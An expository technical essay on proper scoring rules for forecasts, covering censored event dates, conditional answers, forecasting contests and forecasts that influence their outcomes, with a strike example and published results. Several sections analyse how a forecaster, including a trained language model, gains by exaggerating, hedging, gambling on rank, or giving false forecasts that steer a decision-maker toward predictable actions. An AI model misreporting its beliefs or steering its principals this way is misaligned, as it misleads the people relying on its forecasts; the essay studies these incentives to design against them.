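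| Joint Brier | Yes | Yes, for the grid's cells | Cell probabilities | None, once the bands are fixed | Near misses; differences shrink on fine grids |
| Energy | Yes | Yes, if $0 < \beta < 2$ and the average of $\lVert X\rVert^{\beta}$ is finite | Samples | Common scale needed | None in theory; low weight on dependence |
| Other kernel scores | Yes, if $h$ meets the condition | Depends on $h$ | Samples | Depend on $h$ | Depend on $h$ |
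| Dawid–Sebastiani | Yes | No | Means and covariances, or enough samples | Do not affect comparisons | Everything beyond means and covariances |
| Variogram | Yes | No | Samples | Quantities must be comparable | A shift common to all quantities; most features of the marginals |
| Copula term alone, ranks from the forecaster's own marginals | No | No | A joint density | None | Rewards false marginals |
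| Fixed-weight sum of proper scores | Yes | If one part is, or if the parts together determine the forecast | Whatever the parts need | Weights set the exchange rate | Only what every part misses |

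## Theory of scoring dates, events that may not happen and conditional answers

Scores for joint forecasts assume that the evaluator eventually sees the whole outcome, which often doesn't happen with the dockworkers' strike. If no strike has begun by July 30, when the 90 days run out, the evaluator does not know whether one will begin in August or never. There is also no actual loss to compare with the forecast, and if the government stayed out, there is nothing to compare with the answer about intervention. Scoring only the answers that have an outcome is either harmless or teaches a model to exaggerate, depending on the details.

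### Dates with a cutoff

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that an event had not happened by a certain time. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology treat the case in which every forecast has the same horizon $\tau$. For a strike on day $t$ the evaluator records $\min(t, \tau)$, which is the start day if the strike begins in time and 90 otherwise. The remedy is to cut off the forecast in the same way, by moving all probability of a later start to day 90, and then to apply an ordinary proper score. For the CRPS this means stopping the integral at the horizon:

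$$\text{CRPS}_\tau(F, t) = \int_0^{\tau} \big(F(s) - \mathbf{1}\{t \le s\}\big)^2 \, ds,$$

where $F(s)$ is the forecast probability that the strike begins by day $s$. The formula never uses $F$ beyond day 90, so it also works for a strike that may never happen. An honest forecast has the best expected score, and any other forecast that does as well must agree with it up to the horizon.

Suppose the forecast probability that the strike has begun rises evenly from 0 on May 1 to 0.6 on day 90, so that $F(s) = s/150$. If no strike begins by day 90, the penalty is $\int_0^{90} (s/150)^2\,ds = 10.8$ days. If the strike begins on day 30, the penalty is 22.8 days, of which 0.4 is for the probability given to an earlier start and 22.4 is for the probability still missing after day 30. A forecaster who believes this forecast expects a penalty of 16.2 days from reporting it and 27 days from ruling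 out a strike. The log score has a similar version, in which the penalty is the negative log of the density at the start day if the strike begins by day 90, and of the probability of "not by day 90" if it does not. In this example, the log penalty is 5.01 for a strike on day 30 and 0.92 for no strike by day 90.

If the evaluator scored only the strikes that began in time, the honest forecast would have an average penalty of 19.8 days, while a forecast that rises evenly to 1 instead of 0.6 would average 15. A model trained this way would therefore learn to predict that a strike is certain.

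*Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) mistakenly presented its "Survival-CRPS", a score for forecasts of survival times, as proper. The score uses the full CRPS when the event happens before the cutoff and only the part up to the cutoff when it does not. Probability placed far beyond the cutoff therefore adds to the penalty if the event happens early and adds nothing otherwise. A forecaster can avoid that extra penalty by moving all the late probability to just after the cutoff. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) credits David Rindt and coauthors with showing in 2022 that the score need not be proper.

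Taggart and colleagues tested these scores on 10,000 simulated products. Each product fails after three stages of random length, which last 3, 2 and 1 months on average. Lucy knows only the overall distribution of failure times, Muli also knows how long the first stage lasted, and Hannah knows the lengths of the first two. All three make the best possible forecast from what they know. Penny and Omar know as much as Hannah, but Penny expects the last stage to last half its true average, and Omar expects three times that average. A sound score should rank Hannah first.

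| Average penalty | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all failures observed | 1.374 | 0.949 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 |
| Linear score (improper) | −0.122 | −0.186 | −0.502 | −0.670 | −0.251 |
| CRPS, only failures by month 4 (improper) | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| Survival-CRPS, cutoff at month 2 (improper) | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
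| Cut-off CRPS, month 6 | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| Cut-off CRPS, month 12 | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |

Penny beats Hannah on all three improper scores. The linear score is minus the forecast density at the outcome, and Penny does better on it because her narrower forecast has twice Hannah's density at the start of the last stage, when failures are most frequent. Hannah has the best cut-off CRPS at both horizons, but Omar ranks above Muli at 6 months and below Muli at 12. The cut-off CRPS adds up Brier scores for every deadline up to the cutoff, and Omar's excessive optimism worsens those scores mostly at later deadlines. A developer who uses 90-day questions to choose the better of two imperfect models may therefore choose the one that is worse over a full year.

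### Single dates and changing cutoffs

Many forecasters give one date instead of a distribution. A summary of a distribution, such as its median, is elicitable if some score makes the honest value the best report. Absolute error elicits the median, and squared error elicits the mean. Taggart and colleagues prove that all quantiles remain elicitable under a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff at day 90, the evaluator replaces any later forecast or outcome with day 90, then applies the usual quantile penalty. For the $\alpha$-quantile, this penalty is $\alpha$ times the error if the forecast was too early and $1-\alpha$ times the error if it was too late. In the strike example, the honest 10th percentile is day 15 and the honest median is day 75. The honest 90th percentile is later than day 90, and the score treats all such dates alike. Adding the penalties for two quantiles gives a score for an interval,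 such as the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

The mean date of an event is not elicitable when observation stops at a cutoff. Suppose a strike starts on day 20 with probability 0.9 and on day 100 with probability 0.1, so the mean is day 28. If the later date is day 400 instead, the mean is day 58. With a cutoff at day 90, both distributions produce the same records, so no score computed from those records can make 28 the best answer in one case and 58 in the other. Asking a model for the "expected date" of an event is therefore a poor choice whenever some questions will close before the event happens.

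This is common in the Bureau's own forecasts. Taggart and colleagues compared two flood forecasting systems at eight places in an Australian river catchment, scoring forecasts of when the river would first pass a given flood level within 168 hours. The forecasts came from 665 issue times, and in over 81% of them the river did not reach even the minor flood level in time. The systems' cut-off CRPS still differed at that level, at 3.29 and 3.74 hours (p = 0.031). They also forecast when the wind in Sydney's Botany Bay would first exceed 15 knots during an 18-hour period. Corrections learned from 2023 data reduced the average interval penalty in 2024 from 6.02 hours to 2.66. Part of that gain came from giving an interval at all, because the uncorrected forecast was a single time, scored as an interval of zero width.

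Questions for language models rarely share one horizon. If the evaluator knows the cutoff for each question, the same score works with that cutoff in place of $\tau$. Medical records are harder because the cutoff may be unknown. A patient whose illness appears on day 30 might otherwise have left the study on day 40 or day 400. Jonkers and colleagues therefore average the score over the possible cutoffs, so that each later deadline counts in proportion to the chance that the patient would still have been under observation. This requires the cutoff to be independent of the event's timing, given the forecaster's information. The condition fails if question writers tend to close strike questions early when talks collapse.

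The estimate of the cutoffs must also be independent of the forecast under evaluation. Some older scores fill in the missing information from the forecast itself. Jonkers and colleagues compared five of these older scores with their own in four simulated settings. In the setting where rival forecasts were built to exploit such scores, three of the older scores ranked the true distribution last among five forecasts. The scores from Jonkers and colleagues ranked it first in every setting.

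Jonkers and colleagues also trained a neural network to generate several event times jointly, cutting off each generated time before computing the energy score. With ten events, the network's penalty on the cut-off data was 1.338, close to the true distribution's 1.313, while a network trained on the recorded times without cutting off its generated times had a penalty of 1.640. On the full, uncensored times, however, the first network's penalty was 14.3, compared with 9.5 for the true distribution. It had learned the period before the cutoff nearly perfectly but made large errors after it. Similarly, training a language model only on 90-day questions doesn't reward accurate one-year forecasts, though the model may generalize to them.

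### Losses from a strike that may never happen

If there is no strike, the question of what the strike cost has no answer. The evaluator could record a loss of zero, but that changes the question from "how much would a strike cost?" to "how much trade will be lost to strikes, counting no strike as zero?" Suppose a forecaster gives a strike a 40% chance and thinks it would cost either $1 billion or $3 billion, with equal probability. Their forecast for the new question has a median of zero and a mean of $0.8 billion. An insurer that covers all strike losses may want that mean, but neither number is a plausible cost for a strike.

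Entering zero also weakens the incentive to forecast the size well. Let $p$ be the probability of a strike and $H(x)$ the probability that a strike, if it happens, costs at most $x$. With zeros entered, the forecast probability of a loss of at most $x$ is $1 - p + pH(x)$. Any error in $H$ is multiplied by $p$ before the CRPS squares it, so the expected penalty is $p^2$ times what it would be if the strike were certain. At $p = 0.1$ this is 1%, compared with 10% if the size were scored only when a strike happens.

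Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, establish when such selective scoring is safe. The evaluator must take the part of the forecast in which a strike happens, rescale it to a total probability of one, and score this conditional forecast. The rescaling removes the incentive to exaggerate the chance of a strike. It also makes the score blind to that chance, since a forecaster who gives a strike 1% and another who gives it 99% get the same score if they agree about what a strike would look like. Holzmann and Klar prove that adding a strictly proper yes-or-no score closes the gap. For the strike, the total penalty can be

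$$S_1(p, z) + z\,\big[S_2(H_{\text{day}}, t) + S_3(H_{\text{loss}\mid t}, x)\big],$$

where $z$ is 1 if a strike begins in time and 0 otherwise, $t$ is its start day and $x$ its cost. The three scores cover whether the strike happens, when it starts if it does, and how much it costs given that start day. Someone who believes the chance of a strike is $q$ expects the first penalty plus $q$ times the bracket. The report cannot change $q$, so honesty is best for each part separately. The parts can use different strictly proper scores, for example the Brier score for "whether" and the CRPS, divided by fixed scales, for the other two.

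The joint log score already has this form, because its penalties add up along a chain of conditional answers. With $h$ and $k$ for the conditional densities of the day and the loss,

$$\text{Log} = \begin{cases} -\ln p - \ln h(t) - \ln k(x \mid t) & \text{if there is a strike} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if there is none.} \end{cases}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and start days spread evenly over the 90 days, a strike that starts on day 30 gets a penalty of 0.51 for "whether" and 4.50 for "when". The total, 5.01, equals the cut-off log score. If the model also gave the correct loss band a probability of 0.5, the size forecast would add 0.69.

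The energy score does not split this way. To use it, an evaluator has to assign "no strike" a position among the dates and losses, such as day 90 and zero dollars. The penalty for a wrong probability then depends on the size of the loss. If everyone agrees that a strike would cost $L$ billion dollars, reporting $p$ when the truth is $q$ adds $L(p-q)^2$ to the expected score on the loss axis. The penalty for errors about what a strike would look like is also multiplied by $p^2$, as it is when the evaluator fills in zeros. Suppose the chance of a strike is 10%, its true cost is 1 or 3 billion with equal chances, and a forecaster predicts 5 or 7 billion. The error adds 0.03 to the expected energy score of the loss and 0.3 to the expected conditional CRPS. Allen and colleagues show that the conditional CRPS is in general not a kernel score, the family to which the energy score belongs.

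The energy score remains strictly proper and may suit a user who cares about events in proportion to their damage. For training on rare events, the split seems better to me than a single energy score, but only if the model can supply usable conditional forecasts.

If a model gives a strike a 2% chance, a list of 100 scenarios will contain about two strikes, which is too few to describe what a strike would cost. If the list contains none, the conditional forecast is undefined. The developer can avoid both problems by asking the model directly what would happen if there were a strike, however low the probability the model gives it.

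### Conditional answers

The same reasoning covers questions such as "if the government intervenes, will the loss exceed 1 billion dollars?" The evaluator waits to see whether the government intervenes, scores the answer for the condition that came true, and ignores the rest. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that this is proper whenever the underlying score is. If $P(a)$ is the probability of condition $a$, $F_a$ the answer for it and $Q_a$ the true conditional distribution, the expected penalty is

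$$\sum_a P(a)\, S(F_a, Q_a),$$

and honesty minimizes every term. The proof assumes that the forecast does not affect which condition comes true, an assumption that fails when conditional forecasts steer a decision. The score also elicits only what happens in cases where the government does intervene, not the effect of intervening.

A condition with probability zero drops out of the sum, so any answer about it scores as well as any other. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish forecasts that are correct for conditions that can occur from forecasts that are also correct for those that cannot. Rare conditions cause a milder version of this problem. If the government intervenes in 2% of cases, 1,000 questions yield about 20 scored answers. If 10 of those 20 strikes are expensive, the true rate of expensive strikes under intervention could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The answer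 also carries only 2% of the weight it would have if intervention were certain, so a poor answer lowers a model's expected score in training only slightly.

One correction, which Boeken and colleagues trace to work by Yiling Chen and coauthors, divides each penalty by the probability of its condition. The 20 answers then count 50 times as much, which restores their average weight, but there are still only 20 of them and the reward becomes much noisier. The evaluator also needs to know the probability independently of the model, because if the divisor were the model's own estimate, the model could lower its penalties by overstating the chance of intervention. For the same reason, developers should not let the model choose the conditions.

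### The most likely scenario and lists of single values

Users often want one scenario instead of a distribution. On a grid of outcomes, a penalty of 1 for naming the wrong cell and 0 for naming the right one elicits the most likely cell. But which cell is most likely depends on how the developer draws the grid. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a strike, spread evenly over three 30-day periods. Each period has a 20% chance and "no strike" has 40%, so the most likely cell is "no strike". If the developer merges the three periods into a single "strike" cell, that cell becomes the most likely, at 60%.

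For quantities on a continuous scale, the most likely value is the peak of the density, or mode. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, prove that no score elicits it, even if every possible density is continuous and has a single peak. Their proof uses a density that is nearly flat between two dates. A tiny bump can put its peak at either of two days while barely changing the expected score of any report. As the bump shrinks, the two days must get equal expected scores. Repeating the argument over every interval shows that the score cannot depend on the report at all. Dearborn and Frongillo show in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) that the mode also cannot be computed from any finite list of summaries that are identifiable, meaning that some average equals zero exactly when the stated value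 is right. A workable substitute counts a date as correct if it falls within, say, five days of the outcome, which elicits the middle of the most probable ten-day window. Taggart and colleagues note that this substitute also fails under a cutoff.

Lists of single values are easier to score. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) show in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that a list of summaries is elicitable if each summary is, because their scores can be added with positive weights. A model scored this way on a median date and a median loss therefore has an incentive to report both honestly. However, the two medians together may describe an impossible outcome. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely: a strike on day 10 that costs 3 billion dollars, one on day 40 that costs 5 billion, and one on day 80 that costs 1 billion. The medians are day 40 and 3 billion dollars, a combination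 with probability zero.

Some summaries of a distribution are elicitable only together with another summary. One test is to mix two distributions that have the same value of the summary. If the mixture has a different value, no score elicits the summary alone. The test can only rule summaries out, since the mode passes it and is still not elicitable. The variance fails, because a strike certain to start on day 10 and one certain to start on day 50 both have zero variance, while an even mixture of the two has a variance of 400. The variance is elicitable together with the mean, because the pair carries the same information as the averages of the quantity and of its square, which are both elicitable. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases (such as the worst 5%), also fails the test, but Fissler and Ziegel prove that it is elicitable together with the quantile that marks where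 those cases begin. Their result refuted a conjecture that such pairs are elicitable only if they reduce to elicitable summaries, as the mean and variance do.

The same principle makes it possible to elicit some of the dependence without a full joint forecast. A model can report the correlation between start day and loss if it also reports both means and both variances, because these five numbers are equivalent to the averages of the day, the loss, their squares and their product. With a cutoff, the day must be defined as "start day or 90, whichever comes first", and the loss must be defined for cases without a strike. Asking for the probability of an event such as "a start in June and a loss above 1 billion dollars" avoids most of these complications, because the Brier score elicits it directly.

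## Theory of contests and of forecasts that influence the outcome

Propriety assumes that a forecaster wants the lowest expected penalty and cannot affect the outcome. But a forecaster in a contest may instead want to finish first, and a forecast can change the outcome when someone acts on it. In either case, a strictly proper score can reward a report that differs from what the forecaster believes.

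### When only rank pays

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, another believes 0.9, and only the one with the better score gets a prize. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event does not happen, which they believe has a probability of 0.2. If the first reports 0.95 instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they believe has a probability of 0.8. The exaggeration raises their expected Brier penalty from 0.160 to 0.183, but this does not matter to a forecaster who only wants the prize.

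Some real contestants have chosen their entries to maximize their chance of winning. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict a college basketball tournament, told an interviewer that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a contest about the events of 2022, who "tried to deliberately structure [their] answers to maximize [their] probability of winning".

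A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive, to hedge. Suppose that each of 12 independent events has a 10% chance and that only the leader knows this, while the rivals say 50% every time. The rivals' average Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. If the leader says 10%, the rivals win only if at least four events happen, which has a probability of 2.6%. If the leader hedges by saying 30%, the rivals need at least five, which has a probability of 0.4%, but the leader's expected penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.13.

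Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that a clear leader can gain by hedging however many events there are, although many organizers assume that honesty is the best strategy in a long enough contest. The gain does become tiny with more events. With 32 events in the same example, hedging cuts the leader's chance of defeat from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 180,000. Monroe and colleagues also find that two rivals stay roughly honest if both have a real chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's reports.

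### Questions with a shared hidden cause

The questions in a benchmark are rarely independent. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that in September 2024 forecasts political and economic events of 2025, many of which depend on the coming presidential election. An honest system averages over both possible winners. A system that assumes one winner will do very well or very badly, so it has a better chance of ranking first.

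They reduce the problem to coin flips. One coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Someone secretly picks one of them with equal chances and flips it repeatedly, and forecasters must give a probability of heads for every flip in advance. Any single flip has a 50% chance of heads, so the honest forecast is 0.5, with a log penalty of 0.693 per flip. A forecaster who commits to 2/3 has an expected penalty of 0.637 per flip if that is the right coin and 0.868 if it is the wrong one. These average 0.752, so committing is worse in expectation, as it must be under a strictly proper score. But if the honest forecaster competes with two others, one committed to each coin, it comes first in only about 4% of contests with 100 flips.

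The honest forecaster is held back by having to answer each flip separately, which leaves out the dependence between flips. A joint forecast can include it by giving each full sequence $x$ the average of its probabilities under the two coins:

$$P(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}P_{2/3}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{1/3}(x).$$

Every flip still has a marginal probability of 0.5. But the average of two probabilities is at least half of the larger one, so

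$$-\ln P(x) \;\le\; \ln 2 + \min\{-\ln P_{2/3}(x),\; -\ln P_{1/3}(x)\}.$$

The joint forecast scores at most ln 2, or 0.693, below the better commitment in total, however many flips there are. Answering 0.5 separately for each flip scores below the right commitment by an average of 5.7 over 100 flips and 57 over 1,000. Written as a chain of conditional answers, the joint forecast gives heads a probability of 50% on the first flip, 56% after one head and 63% after three heads in a row.

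The joint forecast can't outscore both commitments, because it averages the two and an average never exceeds the larger number. A prize that depends only on rank therefore favors commitment, even though the winner's lead over the joint forecast is at most 0.693 and the wrong commitment ends up more than 20 points behind on average over 100 flips.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, with a different forecast date for each, so that no single hidden event affects all the results. With ten separately chosen coins, each flipped 100 times, a committed forecaster would almost certainly have to guess all ten correctly to beat the joint forecast, which has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. But if 1,000 forecasters enter, one may well succeed, so the top score on a long leaderboard probably overstates the winner's skill. This can happen even if no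 model gambles on purpose, because different accidental biases have the same effect. Paleka and colleagues are unsure whether current models commit in this way, because the models' answers to related questions are not very consistent.

### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do exactly as well as the truth.

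They propose a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With $n$ forecasters and Brier penalties $B_1, \dots, B_n$ between 0 and 1, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} B_j - B_i\Big).$$

These probabilities are never negative and always sum to one. Forecasters cannot change their rivals' penalties, so each maximizes their chance of winning by reporting honestly, which minimizes their own expected penalty. In the two-person example, the first forecaster's expected chance of winning is 50.5% if they report 0.8 and 49.4% if they report 0.95. Dividing each forecaster's score by the sum of all the scores would also produce valid probabilities, but it would reward false reports because the sum depends on the outcome.

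With several events, the organizer averages the winning probabilities across events, and honest forecasting remains optimal even if the events are correlated. The lottery also works for outcomes with many categories, so an organizer could use it for a joint grid. The joint Brier score would need to be halved to fit the range from 0 to 1. The log score can't be used because it has no upper limit.

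However, even a perfect forecaster wins with a probability of at most $2/n$, or 4% in a field of 50. Witkowski and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, this version almost always picks the best forecaster. But it requires independent events, so it can't be used for questions like the coin flips. If every question depends on the same event, no contest can reliably find the best forecaster, because a thousand copies of one question carry no more information than one.

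Developers who control the reward can avoid the problem by using the scores themselves instead of ranks, as GRPO does.

### Who chooses the questions

Even a forecaster rewarded by score can gain from choosing which questions to answer. Forecasting the base rate gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 on questions with a 50% base rate, but only 0.0475 on questions with a 5% base rate. An expert who answers only the 50% questions and lowers the average penalty to 0.15 therefore looks about three times worse than someone who repeats the base rate on the 5% questions. If the organizer adds up penalties instead of averaging them, a forecaster who answers nothing gets a perfect total of zero.

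One remedy is to fill in each skipped question with a reference forecast, such as the base rate or a market price, fixed before anyone answers. If the reference is $r$ and the forecaster believes $q$, answering honestly lowers the expected penalty by $(q-r)^2$ compared with skipping. Honest answers therefore never hurt in expectation, and they help most where the forecaster disagrees most with the reference.

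The organizer's choice of questions also affects the ranking. Paleka and colleagues consider a benchmark with 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no special knowledge of the toss-ups gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but gets a score of 0.15 on the toss-ups averages about 0.10, and so ranks higher, since lower is better. Questions can also be concentrated in one subject. In one count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, about half came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates.

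Selecting questions because they already have an answer can reveal what the answer is. A question about whether a country will have a civil war before 2036 can have an answer in 2024 only if the war has begun, so a model can infer "yes" from the fact that the question is resolved, without forecasting. In two published datasets, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% and 10% of the questions revealed their answers in this way. Training on such questions can teach a model to exaggerate, much as scoring only the strikes that began in time would.

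### Forecasts that guide a decision

Now suppose the forecaster does want the lowest expected penalty, but someone, called the principal in the literature, acts on the forecast. For example, a mediator can propose one of two settlements to the dockworkers and their employers. Settlement A would prevent the strike with probability 0.6 and settlement B with probability 0.1. The mediator asks a model for both probabilities, proposes the settlement with the higher forecast, and scores only that forecast, because the other settlement is never tried.

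If the model is honest, the mediator proposes A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the model says A is hopeless but honestly gives B a probability of 0.1, the mediator proposes B. The expected penalty then falls to 0.09, but the chance of preventing the strike also falls, from 60% to 10%. The false forecast about A adds no penalty because nobody tries A.

Switching to the log score does not help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts a 2010 theorem by Othman and Sandholm about principals who always choose the action with the best forecast. No score that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that such a principal picks the action that is actually best. Strictly proper scores give lower expected penalties when outcomes are more predictable, so they reward a forecaster for steering the principal toward predictable actions, including those that are certain to fail.

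Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result that covers other ways of deciding, including some that involve randomness. For example, a mediator might propose B only if the model gives it a probability of exactly 0.2. Reporting 0.2 then has an expected penalty of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for honest answers that lead to A. The model therefore gains from a false forecast even about the settlement that the mediator tries. Few people decide this way, but the example shows why no ordinary score can guarantee honesty without assumptions about how the principal decides.

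### Randomizing the choice or sharing the result

Every forecast can be tested if the principal gives each action some chance of being chosen, and Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that strict honesty about all actions requires this. The principal then divides the penalty by the probability of the chosen action, the same correction as for rare conditions. Suppose the mediator proposes the better-looking settlement 95% of the time and the other one 5%. The division cancels these probabilities, so the expected penalty is always the sum of the expected penalties for the two settlements. That sum is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 for honest answers and 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69 for a model that calls A hopeless.

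But the mediator must actually propose the bad settlement one time in twenty, and the division again makes the reward noisier. Hudson doubts that people can commit to actions that are bad enough, or know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Very small probabilities would also require a very large amount of training data.

Another approach gives the forecaster a stake in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe a principal who sells an expert shares in the project. Suppose that preventing the strike is worth 1 and that the mediator offers shares at prices that rise evenly from 0 to 1. An expert who thinks that the recommended settlement will succeed with probability $p$ buys every share that costs less than $p$, and so reveals $p$. With $y = 1$ for success and 0 for failure, the profit is

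$$p\,y - \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,y - (p-y)^2\,\big],$$

which is half of the success minus the Brier penalty. An honest expert expects to earn 0.18 by recommending A and only 0.005 by recommending B.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that if a score ensures the recommendation is always honest, it can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the outcome, the recommended action's expected value to the principal. This value determines the whole forecast for a single yes-or-no event, but a joint forecast of a strike's date and cost contains more information. Any extra reward for accuracy about the rest, including the dependence between date and cost, could again lead the forecaster to recommend predictable actions over good ones. The principal must also assign a numerical value to every outcome, which Hudson considers notoriously difficult when the forecaster is an AI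 system.

Boeken and colleagues avoid the limit by adding an assumption. If the principal knows that any two actions differ in expected value by more than some amount $\Delta$, the reward can be the realized value plus a strictly proper score of the whole distribution, with the score scaled to lie between 0 and $\Delta$. Accuracy then can never make up for recommending a worse action. They suggest that the assumption may hold for bold choices such as a risky operation. It fails when actions have similar expected values, which is often when people most want advice.

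### Removing the reward for predictability

A principal can also subtract the part of the penalty that comes from the uncertainty of the outcome itself. If the same forecast applies to $n$ separate cases in which the principal takes the same action, and a share $\hat p$ of them succeed, Boeken and colleagues score the forecast $f$ by

$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

An honest forecast scores zero on average however uncertain the outcome is, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the principal toward a predictable action. Computing the score requires at least two outcomes for each action taken, which may be feasible for traffic or advertising but not for a single strike. The score also gives the forecaster no reason to be honest about actions that the principal does not take. For example, if a model falsely calls action A hopeless, so the principal takes B, the model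 still averages zero as long as its forecast for B is honest.

Hudson achieves a similar effect with two or more competing forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own penalty minus the average penalty of the others, the same difference that determines the odds in the lottery of Witkowski and colleagues. A more predictable action lowers everyone's penalty equally, so nobody gains from it. Suppose the mediator believes the more favorable forecast for each settlement. If one forecaster calls A hopeless and the other honestly says 0.6, the mediator still proposes A, and the false forecast has an expected penalty 0.36 higher than its rival's. If a forecaster instead inflates B to 0.9, the mediator proposes B, and the inflated forecast has an expected penalty 0.64 higher than its rival's. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game the principal takes the best action and all forecasts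 about it are honest. Conversely, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If their information differs, a forecaster may again gain by misreporting. Suppose the mediator averages the two forecasts, and the second forecaster mistakenly gives B a probability of 0.55. With honest reports, the mediator would propose A, and neither forecaster would have an advantage. But if the first forecaster says A has no chance, the average for A falls to 0.30, below the 0.325 for B. The mediator then proposes B, and the first forecaster, who knows that B's true probability is 0.1, expects to win by 0.20.

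Hudson's experiments are more encouraging about disagreement than this example. They used small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and training deliberately accounted for each forecast's effect on the decision. Networks trained on their own scores became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy improved, even when random changes to a network made its two competing forecasts differ. Averaging the forecasts instead of using the favorable-forecast rule made no major difference. But these random disagreements are milder than a lasting advantage in knowledge, so the experiments do not show what happens when one forecaster knows much more than another.

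Another remedy is to offset the expert's own interest in the decision. A consultant, for example, might also sell one of the options. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scores for such cases. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists a further option, which is to score advice against something the decision cannot affect, such as an event that happens before the decision. This restores ordinary propriety, but only for questions that have such a substitute.

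### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the outcome even if no single person acts on it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper's AI system that publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a bank. Readers react by withdrawing money or leaving it in, and the actual probability becomes

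$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

A forecast $p$ is self-consistent if $f(p) = p$, which here is true of 10%, 60% and 90%. All three are honest, but their expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so forecasting a probable run at 90% scores as well on average as forecasting an improbable one at 10%. Announcing that a run is certain has the lowest expected penalty, 0.054, even though it is dishonest, because the announcement raises the actual probability only to 94.6%.

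Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities they brought about. For two outcomes, special scores can make this error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, but they have to penalize the same error enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, which includes every joint forecast, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

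Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds 50%, which then prevents the outbreak. Otherwise the government does nothing and the outbreak happens. Any single probability is therefore wrong, but a pair of conditional forecasts ("few cases with distancing, many without") is right whatever the government does. Conditioning works if the conditions cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. For the strike, conditioning on government intervention alone might not be enough, because a published forecast could also lead importers to build up stocks, which would reduce the loss. The model would then have to condition on stocks too.

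### What training on resolved questions removes

When developers train a model on questions that already have answers, the forecast cannot affect the outcome. If the records show that a mediator proposed settlement A, calling A hopeless no longer switches the case to B and only raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.60. An ordinary proper score therefore rewards honesty during training, and the model gains nothing by trying to steer the outcome.

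Repeated retraining can still lead to a bad outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues study procedures that fit each new forecast to the outcomes that followed the last one. Under suitable conditions, these procedures settle on a self-consistent forecast, and the starting forecast determines which one. In the bank example, a system that starts at 30% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Training gives the system no incentive to cause a bank run for a better score, but it may produce one anyway. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts avoid this drift if the conditions cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome and every action keeps occurring in the data. One round of training with enough data then gives the correct forecast, and further rounds leave it unchanged.

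None of this guarantees how the model will behave in use. Hudson describes several ways steering could appear without any training signal that directly rewards it. A model might search for the answer that will score best, taking its own influence into account. A model trained only on history might start to steer once it knows its answers matter. Companies could also select for steering by accident if they run several models and keep the one with the best live scores.

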